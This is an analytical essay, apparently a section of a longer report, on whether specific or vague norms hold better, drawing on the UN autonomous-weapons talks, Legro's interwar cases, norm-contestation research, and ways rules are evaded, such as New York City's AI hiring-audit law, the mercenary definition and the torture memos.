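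Turkey was equally open about how it read the provisions on human control. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey could accept the constructively ambiguous wording only because it believed that it was agreeing to nothing new.

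Other governments had the details removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that their diplomats deleted wording on "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours of talks. The investigation relied on anonymous sources, but an earlier document shows why the deleted wording mattered. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the previous month's draft, called predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

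That draft had already lost another safeguard, which would have restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted it back, along with its proposed ban on targeting people. It gave the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying soldiers but returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

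On October 29, 2026, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", without specifying that it be binding. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, while nine countries abstained. When the convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The vaguer wording drew more support, as defenders of open terms would expect, but the General Assembly also has more members than the convention, so the difference between 163 and 98 is not a clean measure of the effect of vagueness.

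Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the opening day, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Løvold says they preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened over the week. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no commitment to make it binding. Russia reportedly objected even to that. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

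The conference ended by giving the experts two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding what legal force it would have. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on unnamed sources, but the documents that Ziegler (2026) collected in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* support his account of the result. In those documents, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

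Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have a mandate to draft something. But it is still unclear what a human must do, and now it is also unclear whether governments will have to comply.

### Who decides what the words mean

Critics' main objection to open terms is that somebody has to interpret them, and the strongest party's interpretation may be the one that counts. In national law, a regulator or a court interprets vague phrases, but the states in Geneva, for example, have created no such body for human control. A small country that reads "control" strictly restrains only itself, while a military power that reads it loosely goes on to build the weapons. Crootof expects state practice to make the phrase more concrete, but most of that practice will come from the states that have such weapons.

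An open term can also take the place of agreement, because governments that share a phrase can report progress for years while disagreeing about the questions it was meant to settle. The Lieber Institute argues that "meaningful human control" has still not become a clear and enforceable standard. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, six countries and ten companies promised in November 2026 that AI would undergo outside testing "where appropriate", which lets them disagree about when testing is due.

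Defenders of open terms reply that the precise treaty critics prefer was never on offer. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so it would hardly have accepted a minimum review time for each target. A shared phrase at least gives other governments something to hold Russia to, and a state that has endorsed human control must explain itself when a machine kills the wrong people. Later drafters can also build on the existing text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the September report did not reflect all the experts' progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

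Crootof proposes a further safeguard, which she calls an interpretive floor: no reading of "meaningful human control" may weaken the existing duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take feasible precautions. This would rule out a reading so strict that it endangered the people it was meant to protect, but it does little about one that is too lax. State Z could still treat its programming as control as long as its weapons hit lawful targets. To prevent that, the text would also need to set a minimum for what the human does, such as the requirement to review targets, which the United States and Russia reportedly removed.

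The majority could instead write an exact treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel land mines in 1997. Campaigners had argued that the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered mines, and the United States had answered that mines which deactivate themselves were not indiscriminate. The new treaty banned mines whether or not they deactivate themselves, so its members could no longer make that argument. But the United States and Russia never joined, and European countries have recently withdrawn over threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026). An exact treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without the two countries that did most to keep the Geneva text vague.

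## Do specific norms hold better than vague ones?

An exact treaty on autonomous weapons could be worth having even if Russia and the United States did not join at first, provided that exact norms hold better than vague ones. Many scholars have found that idea plausible, but few have tested it directly, and one of the works they cite for it includes a test whose results mostly contradicted it.

### Where the claim comes from

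In their 1998 article, Finnemore and Sikkink collected hypotheses about which norms become influential. One was that norms are more likely to be effective if they are "clear and specific, rather than ambiguous and complex". They reported this as other people's view, without testing it, and cited the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, the international lawyer Thomas Franck and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro.

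They also listed rival hypotheses, which tend to get less attention from people who draft rules. One is that a norm's content matters more than its form. Sikkink and Margaret Keck argued that norms spread especially well between cultures if they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, particularly when the chain from cause to harm is short, or if they demand legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. "Do not drink" is about as clear as a norm can be, so clarity was evidently not enough for a norm to succeed.

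Another hypothesis is that new norms do better when people can connect them to old ones. Campaigners against female circumcision gained little support when they used that name, because many people think well of male circumcision. They gained more after they began calling the practice mutilation and campaigning against it as violence against women.

If these hypotheses are right, a norm against machines that decide to kill has a good chance of holding whatever its wording, because the harm is bodily and the causal chain is short. A norm on hiring can draw support from the principle of equality of opportunity. A norm about software that ranks a president's options is less likely to hold, because several people and systems stand between the ranking and anyone's death. These differences make the effect of specificity hard to study. The clearest norms often concern the most shocking acts, so when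 they hold, researchers can't easily tell whether the clarity of the norm or the shock of the act was responsible.

### Legro's eight cases

In *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro (1997) examines three kinds of warfare that governments condemned between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of poison gas. In the Second World War, the main powers broke the norms against the first two on a huge scale but did not use gas against one another's forces.

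Legro rated each norm on three traits. Specificity is how clear and simple the norm's requirements are. Durability is how long it has been in force and how well it has survived earlier challenges. Concordance is how widely governments have accepted it in treaties and diplomacy. He combined the three into one index of robustness. The prediction was that countries would keep to norms with a high score and break those with a low one.

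He compared the index with a rival explanation, organisational culture, meaning each military organisation's settled beliefs about how to fight. A navy that saw submarines as weapons against trade would plan to sink merchant ships whatever treaties its government had signed. An army that thought gas didn't suit its way of fighting would neglect it and have little ready when war came.

The combined index matched what happened in 3.5 of the eight cases, and organisational culture matched seven. Legro concluded that norms matter, but not necessarily in the ways their proponents had argued, and often to a lesser extent.

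A combined index can hide a good predictor among bad ones. Legro did not report a separate score for each trait, but readers can calculate one from his ratings using his rules, counting a "medium" rating as a mixed prediction worth half a match.

| Predictor | Matches out of 8 | Whose calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational culture | 7 | Legro's |
| Specificity alone | 5.5 | Re-scoring |
| Combined index | 3.5 | Legro's |
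| Concordance alone | 3.5 | Re-scoring |
| Durability alone | 2 | Re-scoring |

Rating every norm "medium" would score 4 matches, which makes a useful benchmark. Specificity beats it by 1.5 matches, concordance and the combined index fall just short of it, and durability does much worse. So although scholars could cite this result against the whole family of claims about robust norms, it looks mildly favourable to the claim about specificity.

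This evidence only mildly favours the view that specific norms hold better. The eight cases cover only three norms, and a norm's wording is the same for every country it covers, so the cases are much less independent than they look. Culture, Legro's rival explanation, can differ between two countries under the same norm, which gave it more chances to match the outcomes. One scholar made all the ratings, and he knew how the war had gone. Singling out specificity after seeing the scores also makes it look better than it should, because the best of three weak predictors will often do fairly well by chance.

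The biggest difficulty is the ban on gas. It was the only one of the three norms that held, so any trait that predicts compliance has to get this case right. But there are explanations besides specificity for why nobody used gas. Each side feared retaliation, and most armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare. Legro's own explanation was military culture. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the political scientist Richard Price's argument that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that their association with poison, which governments had already prohibited, helped sustain the ban. Any of these might have kept gas out of the war even if the ban had been vaguer. I would treat the 5.5 only as a reason to look harder at specificity.

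### Breaking a norm and weakening it

Legro's cases also don't quite measure robustness, because they record what countries did in one war. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength and that norms can survive a great deal of non-compliance. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one requiring a formal declaration of war. They conclude that these norms became obsolete, were replaced by other norms or were modified, rather than simply disappearing.

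Both studies discuss submarine warfare. Legro counted the sinking of merchant ships as a failure of the norm. Percy and Sandholtz would say that the sinkings alone can't establish how strong the norm was. If they are right, Legro's results are evidence about whether states obey a specific norm under extreme pressure, but only indirect evidence about whether the norm lasts.

However, by "die" they mean "cease to exist in any form", so a norm could lose nearly all its practical effect and still count as alive. For example, a norm of human authority over hiring could survive mainly in employers' press statements and do little to help rejected job applicants.

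Other researchers count clarity as part of a norm's strength. In *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, Stimmer (2025) defines strength as the extent of collective expectations about how to apply a norm, with precision as one of two indicators. By that definition, a more precise norm is stronger, other things being equal, regardless of how anyone acts on it. Her work can therefore show how norms gain and lose clarity, but not that clarity makes them last. Assessments of robustness vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions, according to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025). Measurement choices like these help explain why.

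Specific wording can strengthen a norm by making breaches easier to see and by making it easier for people to act together against the offender. It can also weaken a norm by making it easier to evade, or too rigid to survive when circumstances change. The evidence for these effects differs in kind.

### Seeing a breach

Stimmer's method is useful for the first effect. She divides an argument about a norm into a frame, the rule somebody invokes, and a claim, the action they say follows from it. In 2002, for example, during a debate about the UN mission in Bosnia, the United States wanted to exempt its peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. It first invoked Article 98 of the court's statute. Other Security Council members replied that Article 16 was the relevant rule, and that it allowed immunity only case by case, for one year, with the Council's agreement.

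The United States then accepted Article 16 as the frame but claimed that it permitted automatic renewal every year. The other members pointed to the statute's negotiating history, which did not support that reading, and the United States settled for a one-year exemption. In Stimmer's terms, agreement on the frame had left it with fewer claims it could defend. If Article 16 had allowed immunity "for a reasonable period", the Americans would have had much more room to argue. The precise wording limited the exemption they got but did not prevent it.

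George W. Bush's statements about torture show how vagueness can help conceal what a government does. When he said "The United States does not torture", he affirmed the prohibition without specifying which treatment of prisoners it ruled out. Stimmer uses the term "covert exceptionalism" for cases where a government professes a norm while hiding conduct that is difficult to reconcile with it. If other governments know about the conduct and keep quiet, their silence weakens the shared understanding of the norm. In this case some spoke out, and the United States largely abandoned its contested interpretations after criticism intensified. An employer can similarly say "A human reviews every decision" for years without specifying what a review involves.

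More direct evidence on compliance comes from courts. In the 1990s the political scientist James Spriggs found that US federal agencies that lost Supreme Court cases changed their policies more when the Court's opinion was specific. Officials who must put a human in charge of their agency's software are in the same position, since they too have their own goals and routines but must act on someone else's words.

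But judges choose how specific to be, and their choice may depend partly on how they expect officials to react. Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg modelled this choice in "The Value of Vagueness" (2008). In their model, a clear ruling makes defiance easy for outsiders to recognise, which puts pressure on officials to comply. If officials are likely to defy the court anyway, their open defiance of a clear ruling would expose the court's weakness, so the judges may prefer to be vague. Judges may also be vague because the officials know more about the subject and can be trusted to use that knowledge well.

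The model supports the idea that clarity exposes breaches, but it weakens the evidence that clarity causes compliance. If judges save their clearest rulings for officials who are likely to obey, those rulings will be obeyed more often even if the wording makes no difference. The same could be true of rules on AI. A regulator might write exact requirements for banks, which are used to supervision, and vague ones for small employers it cannot inspect.

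Clear wording also doesn't help much when the facts are in dispute. After a chemical attack in Syria in 2017, the United States launched missiles at Syrian forces. Russia condemned the strikes but did not question the ban on chemical weapons. Vladimir Putin first attributed the attack to rebels, and a year later questioned whether it had happened. Stimmer argues that disputes about facts damage a norm less than disputes about its meaning, because both sides still affirm the rule. That may well be true, but the offender still avoids accountability.

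The human-authority norm is especially open to the defence that it was followed, because an employer can fully agree that a human must make the decision and then insist that a human did. Specific wording helps only if it specifies something that leaves a record. A log can show whether a recruiter opened the CV before rejecting the applicant, but whether the recruiter gave it "genuine consideration" is still mostly a question about the recruiter's state of mind, and adding adjectives to the rule doesn't change that.

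### Acting together

Thomas Schelling argued, in discussing poison gas, that enemies who can't negotiate need a limit simple enough for both to find. Finnemore and Sikkink make a related point about governments that can negotiate. Writing a norm into international rules and organisations clarifies what counts as a violation and gives governments procedures for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. Their example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped governments coordinate near-universal sanctions and a very intrusive inspection system.

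Iraq had also just lost a war to a coalition that included the most powerful country in the world, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the rules. Other norms have spread without such help. By around 1930, twenty countries, about a third of those that then existed, had given women the vote, and the norm spread quickly after that. It spread in much the same way in Latin America, where governments had created a commission on women's issues, and in regions that had nothing comparable.

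However, suffrage is a weak counterexample to the value of specificity, because the demand was simple from the start. A country either lets women vote on the same terms as men or it doesn't. The case suggests that a norm can do without formal institutions, at least if its content is already clear. "Meaningful human control" is not clear, so its supporters probably have a greater need for an organisation that can define it.

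Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely take off before about a third of states have adopted them, and that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm's purpose fails without it. For land mines, the critical states were those that made or used them, so support for a ban from France and Britain in 1997 counted for more than support from a country that had no mines. The norm spread even though the United States did not join the ban.

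Far more than a third of countries, 163 in all, voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States, which are among the states that matter most, voted against. A more specific text could help other countries recognise violations and respond together, though it could do little to bring in a government that objects to its purpose.

Competing firms have a coordination problem too. An employer willing to pay for careful review may hold back because its rivals won't. An exact shared standard could reassure it if it could find out whether its rivals were complying. None of this research followed firms in that position, so the argument is by analogy.

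### Bending and breaking

The strongest evidence against specificity comes from cases where a norm's challengers were stronger than its defenders. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies to ask why some successful challenges of this kind abolish a norm and others only limit it. When the wider setting was changing and the norm was precise, nobody could reinterpret it to fit the new circumstances, and it died. Vague norms survived in stable settings, where challengers reinterpreted them to apply to less.

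This mechanism makes sense. An army that finds a vague norm inconvenient can argue that the norm never covered its new weapon. If the norm plainly does cover the weapon, the army must either give up the weapon or reject the norm. But the settings differed as well as the wording, so comparing the two outcomes can't establish how much precision contributes by itself. The case studies are also illustrations chosen to develop a theory. And if Percy and Sandholtz are right that supposedly dead norms have usually changed into something else, the difference between a norm dying and being cut down is smaller than it looks.

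Recent law on automated decisions fits the pattern loosely. Colorado's detailed 2024 act faced fast-changing technology and strong opponents, and it was repealed before it took effect, while Europe's more open Article 22 has remained in force since 2018. However, the SCHUFA ruling widened Article 22's reach, whereas Panke and Petersohn would expect strong challengers to narrow a vague norm. Colorado also replaced its act with another list, which looks more like revising the norm than abandoning it. Both examples are also statutes, and a legislature can quickly repeal a statute while the norm behind it persists.

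A vague norm that survives will keep causing disputes about its meaning. Whether that matters depends on the kind of dispute. Lisbeth Zimmermann, Nicole Deitelhoff and three co-authors compared six cases in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). Four were contemporary: the prohibition of torture, the ban on commercial whaling, the duty to prosecute through the International Criminal Court, and the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other countries should act when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocities. The other two, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, were historical. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) had already explored the responsibility to protect and whaling.

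They found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers attack their validity, but remain robust when challengers dispute only how to apply them, as long as such disputes do not become permanent. Asking whether a recruiter's review was meaningful is a dispute about application, while asking why a human should decide at all when the software is more accurate is an attack on validity. On this evidence, the second challenge is more likely to weaken the norm, and more exact wording doesn't answer it.

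Lesch and Marxsen (2023), in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War*, note that disputes about how a norm applies can make it more specific. In 2008, after a cyclone hit Myanmar and its rulers restricted foreign aid, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted the Security Council to invoke the responsibility to protect and send relief without the rulers' consent. Hardly anyone supported him. Stimmer classes the episode as a clarification, because it became clearer that the norm did not extend to natural disasters.

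Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, use the same episode to show that people can disagree about a norm without realising it. French policy had held for decades that any kind of emergency might require human protection, so Kouchner was applying the norm as France understood it. The British employers who told the regulator that their software merely supported decisions may likewise have accepted the norm and assumed that everybody else meant the same thing by it. A more specific norm would have exposed the disagreement sooner, but it might have lost some supporters.

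The condition about permanence is worrying for weapons because governments have been arguing about "meaningful human control" for more than a decade. Turkey insisted that the September 2026 text created no new legal standards. Formally, this was a view about interpretation, but if enough governments share it, "meaningful human control" adds nothing to existing law. It isn't obvious when a long disagreement about how to apply a norm becomes a disagreement about whether the norm exists.

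Specific wording would not end these arguments either. Stimmer (2019) observes in *Norm Contestation in International Politics* that people still have to interpret even fairly precise rules when unforeseen situations arise, though earlier uses of the rule supply analogies that limit the argument. The drafters of the main treaty on civil and political rights did not foresee the internet, so lawyers later debated whether its right to privacy covers the mass surveillance of people abroad. A rule that recruiters must read every CV would raise similar questions if employers replaced the CV with an interview conducted by software. Clever drafting can't do much to prevent this, and precision brings risks too, as with the strong norm against mercenaries, which Percy (2007) says in *Mercenaries* produced "weak law".

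### From governments to employers

Most of this evidence is about governments, and the advantage of specific norms could be smaller or larger among employers. There are fewer than 200 governments, and journalists, rivals and campaigners watch the important ones closely. An employer that rejects 8,500 people a month because of a score may attract no attention. If specific norms hold better mainly because outsiders can spot a breach, the advantage could mostly disappear among employers nobody is watching. But employers answer to courts and regulators with real powers, which governments mostly don't, so a visible breach may have worse consequences for an employer.

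The studies of norm disputes are most relevant to weapons, where no judge settles arguments between governments. Spriggs's finding is most relevant to public agencies, such as a welfare office that uses software to decide who gets benefits. Private firms fall between the two, and they also have to consider competitors and customers.

Legro found that organisational culture explained behaviour better than any trait of the norms did. This was his strongest result, and it may transfer to employers better than anything about wording, because they have cultures too. If a firm praises recruiters for clearing the queue quickly, they will probably skim the low scorers under a vague policy and find ways to do so under an exact one. A loosely worded policy may be enough at a firm that treats wrongly rejecting an applicant as a serious mistake.

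Finnemore and Sikkink give a reason to think that training can substitute for specific wording. Professions teach their members which values come first, so doctors learn to put life above all else and soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain goals. Two radiologists may share a definite idea of what it means to review a scan, even if their hospital's policy only uses the word "review". The norm is specific for them because specificity depends on how the people bound by a norm understand it. Recruiters lack comparable shared training, as do most managers who approve decisions made with AI. A policy that only requires "review" could therefore hold well in a hospital but badly in a personnel department.

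### An experiment with two wordings

A regulator could get better evidence, at least for employers, by recruiting firms that already use scoring software and randomly giving each of them one of two versions of the same duty. One version would require "meaningful human review" of every rejection. The other would require the recruiter to open the CV before seeing the score, spend at least five minutes on it, and record a reason. Random assignment would avoid the problem in the court studies, because nobody would be matching the wording to the firms most likely to comply.

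The researchers would need to measure something that both versions are meant to achieve. With the firms' consent, they could slip in fictitious applications from well-qualified people, set their scores too low, and count how many the recruiters advanced anyway. Measuring only whether recruiters spent five minutes would favour the exact version by definition.

Suppose recruiters rescued 30 percent of these applications under the vague wording and 40 percent under the exact one. If every result were independent, the researchers would need about 353 planted applications for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. But results within one firm would resemble one another. With 20 planted applications per firm and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number needed rises by a factor of 2.9, to about 1,024 applications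 for each wording. That would take 52 firms for each wording, or 104 in total, which a national regulator could plausibly find.

Reliably separating the effects would take a study with several times as many firms. Within each wording group, the researchers would tell half the firms that outsiders would inspect their records. If the exact wording helped only the firms that expected inspection, it would have helped by making breaches visible. If it also helped the others, it probably did so by telling recruiters what to do. If recruiters spent the required five minutes but rescued no more applicants than before, the firms would have followed the wording without achieving its purpose.

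A difference after three months would be evidence about compliance. To learn about robustness, the researchers would also need to repeat the test a year or two later, preferably after the firms had changed their software and the exact wording might no longer fit the way they hire.

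## How definitions are evaded, and how drafters respond

People can use a rule's exact wording to work out how to evade it as well as how to comply. They can declare that the rule's trigger does not apply to them, avoid meeting one of several required conditions in a definition, interpret a key word narrowly, or stay just under a numerical threshold. Each tactic exempts conduct that the drafters meant to cover. The norm behind the rule may survive if evaders still justify their conduct in its terms and other people still disapprove.

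### Declaring oneself out of scope

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire an auditor every year to compare how the tool treats candidates of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

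New York City's AI hiring law doesn't require a human to decide anything, but whether it applies depends on what the human does. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had supported.

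Suppose the employer with 10,000 applications a month gives the software's score 49 percent of the weight in screening and the recruiter's rating 51 percent. The score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply. But a recruiter with two minutes per file will probably base the rating mostly on the score.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the autumn of 2023, during the law's first months, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city.

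These numbers could reflect widespread violation, but the researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law because they did not know how many it covered. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer might use no such tool, might not have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have paid for an audit and withheld the result, sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Some of these reasons are lawful and some are not, but an outsider can't tell which one applies. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, in which a missing document can't be called a violation without knowing whether the law applied to the employer.

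Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, so the law did change some behaviour. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may be weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

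Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but US regulators treat a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below four-fifths of the most-selected group's. Publishing a ratio below four-fifths could invite a discrimination suit that costs more than the city's fines. Of 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were that low. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Some auditors told them that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The figures are consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits, but don't prove that they did.

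In the last round of public comments on the city's rules, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist", warning that employers would use it to declare themselves out of scope. Software vendors and other businesses wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. *Auditing Work* is not a neutral source, because some of its researchers had submitted comments themselves, but the 23 replies are close to what the groups predicted.

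The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025, which covered the two years to June 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and found that the city had also done little to test employers' claims. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but when auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies, according to DLA Piper.

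The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More enforcement should help with employers who are plainly covered, but it will help less with an employer who can point to the 51 percent.

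Even an employer who admits to being covered can narrow its duty. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that the audit rules don't specify whether to test each component of a hiring system or the whole, so employers can choose whichever takes less work. Illinois avoids part of the problem. Since January 2026, it has required notice and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer there gains less by showing that a human had more say than the AI, since discrimination by the human would also be unlawful.

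New York's rule weakened, but the norm that people should make hiring decisions probably did not. Nobody in the study defended letting software choose the staff. Several employers assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which isn't enough to escape the law but does suggest they thought applicants would mind. Troublingly, employers could use the norm as an excuse, because the claim that a human decides served both to reassure applicants and to avoid the audit.

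### Failing one condition out of six

The treaty definition of a mercenary has six conditions, all of which a fighter must meet. It comes from Article 47 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A mercenary is someone who

- was specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict,
- takes a direct part in the fighting,
- is motivated by private gain and has a promise of pay substantially above that of comparable soldiers,
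- is neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory it controls,
- does not belong to a warring party's armed forces, and
- did not come on official duty as a member of another state's armed forces.

A captured mercenary has no right to be treated as a prisoner of war, so fighters have a strong reason to fall outside the definition of a mercenary. A government can easily arrange this by enlisting its foreign fighters in its own army or giving them citizenship, and a company can do it by hiring them on long contracts rather than for one war. Völkerrechtsblog's *(Don't) Call 'Em Mercenaries* (2022), which quotes the historian Geoffrey Best on how easy the definition is to escape, concludes that it excludes typical employees of Russia's Wagner Group and of the former American company Blackwater.

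Cumulative definitions, which require every condition to be met, miss some of the people they were meant to cover even when nobody is trying to evade them. If 90 percent of those people met each of the six conditions, and the conditions were independent, only 53 percent would meet all six. Evasion makes this worse, because someone evading the definition can choose whichever condition is easiest to fail. Scheimer, a security analyst then working for a defence contractor, observed that private military companies could meet some of the conditions and easily avoid others.

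Percy argues that the law against mercenaries is weak because governments objected to them so strongly, not because governments wanted to go on hiring them. Mercenaries had fought against newly independent states in Africa in the 1960s, and the norm against them was strong. Governments wrote a definition that expressed their objections, which were that mercenaries were foreign, fought for money and belonged to no army. Each objection became a condition, so a fighter could escape the definition by failing to meet any one of them. Governments were then too committed to the norm to make the adjustments a workable law needed. In her summary, states want such law for what it is rather than what it does. In a lecture listed in the University of Alberta's *Subaltern Voices Series* (2007), she added that nobody had ever used this law to control mercenaries, and that most likely nobody could.

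If Percy is right, the norm against mercenaries caused the weak rule and survived it. People still use "mercenary" as an insult, and the companies avoid the word. But governments now depend heavily on those companies, and few have joined the later treaties that make mercenary work a crime. People may now disapprove only of those who are called mercenaries, which would weaken the norm somewhat.

Drafters who feel strongly about automated rejection could make the same mistake. They might define it as a decision made by a learning system, with no human involved, that gives no reasons and allows no appeal. People dislike each of these features, but an employer could escape the whole definition by adding an appeal form that nobody reads.

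### Shrinking a word

On August 1, 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department sent the White House a memorandum on what counted as torture. A federal statute made it a crime to inflict "severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner abroad. The lawyers left the statute's definition in place but interpreted "severe" to mean that physical pain had to match the pain of serious injury, such as "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". Mental suffering had to cause psychological harm lasting months or years. The lawyers took their standard for pain partly from statutes on health benefits, which use "severe pain" to help identify a medical emergency. A second memorandum issued the same day approved ten interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, for a particular prisoner.

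In the New York case, the employers described their own conduct so that it fell outside the law's wording. The Justice Department's lawyers instead changed what the word covered, for every official who relied on their advice. They also challenged the prohibition itself by arguing that Congress could not stop the president from ordering interrogations in wartime.

After the first memorandum leaked in June 2004, the department withdrew it. The replacement, issued that December, called torture abhorrent, rejected the comparison with organ failure and left out the argument about the president's powers. A footnote said that the earlier conclusions about particular techniques would not change. In 2009 President Obama restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, and Congress wrote a similar restriction into law in 2015.

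The evidence on whether the norm against torture weakened is mixed. The government never claimed a right to torture, and it dropped the narrow reading once other people could see it, which suggests the norm kept some force. But in 2016 most Americans told pollsters that torture could be justified at least sometimes. Nobody can say how much the memoranda contributed to that, since terrorism and television may have done more. Still, this kind of evasion threatens a norm more directly than the others do, because a norm depends on what people understand its words to require. If "torture" had come to mean only what the memorandum said, people could have kept condemning torture wholeheartedly while permitting nearly everything they used to condemn.

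Asking for an exact definition is usually reasonable, because people want to know what the law allows. But in 2005 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that nobody has a legitimate interest in knowing precisely how much pain they may inflict before it becomes torture. His argument applies only partly to hiring. An employer has good reasons to use scoring software and to ask what review the law requires, but no good reason to ask how little attention from a recruiter still counts as review.

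### Staying just under a number

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) shows that the number of manufacturing firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Without the rule, the number should decline smoothly as size increases, but there are more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

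Garicano and colleagues estimate from the shape of that distribution that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The cost applies to the whole workforce, so the fiftieth hire is very expensive. If each employee costs €40,000 a year, the fiftieth costs €40,000 plus 2.3 percent of a €2 million payroll, or €86,000 in total. A firm that would gain €60,000 from the extra worker does better to stop at 49. They estimate the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

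Some of those firms may actually employ more than 49 people. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, find that a significant proportion of firms under-report their workforce to stay below the threshold. A firm with 53 workers that declares 49 avoids the duties without giving up any production. The researchers therefore urge caution about cost estimates that assume firms obey the rules, according to *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a summary from IPP, the French institute that published the work. Garicano and colleagues report that their results held up when they tested for various ways of evading the rules. The 3.4 percent is much less certain than the bunching itself, which is not in dispute.

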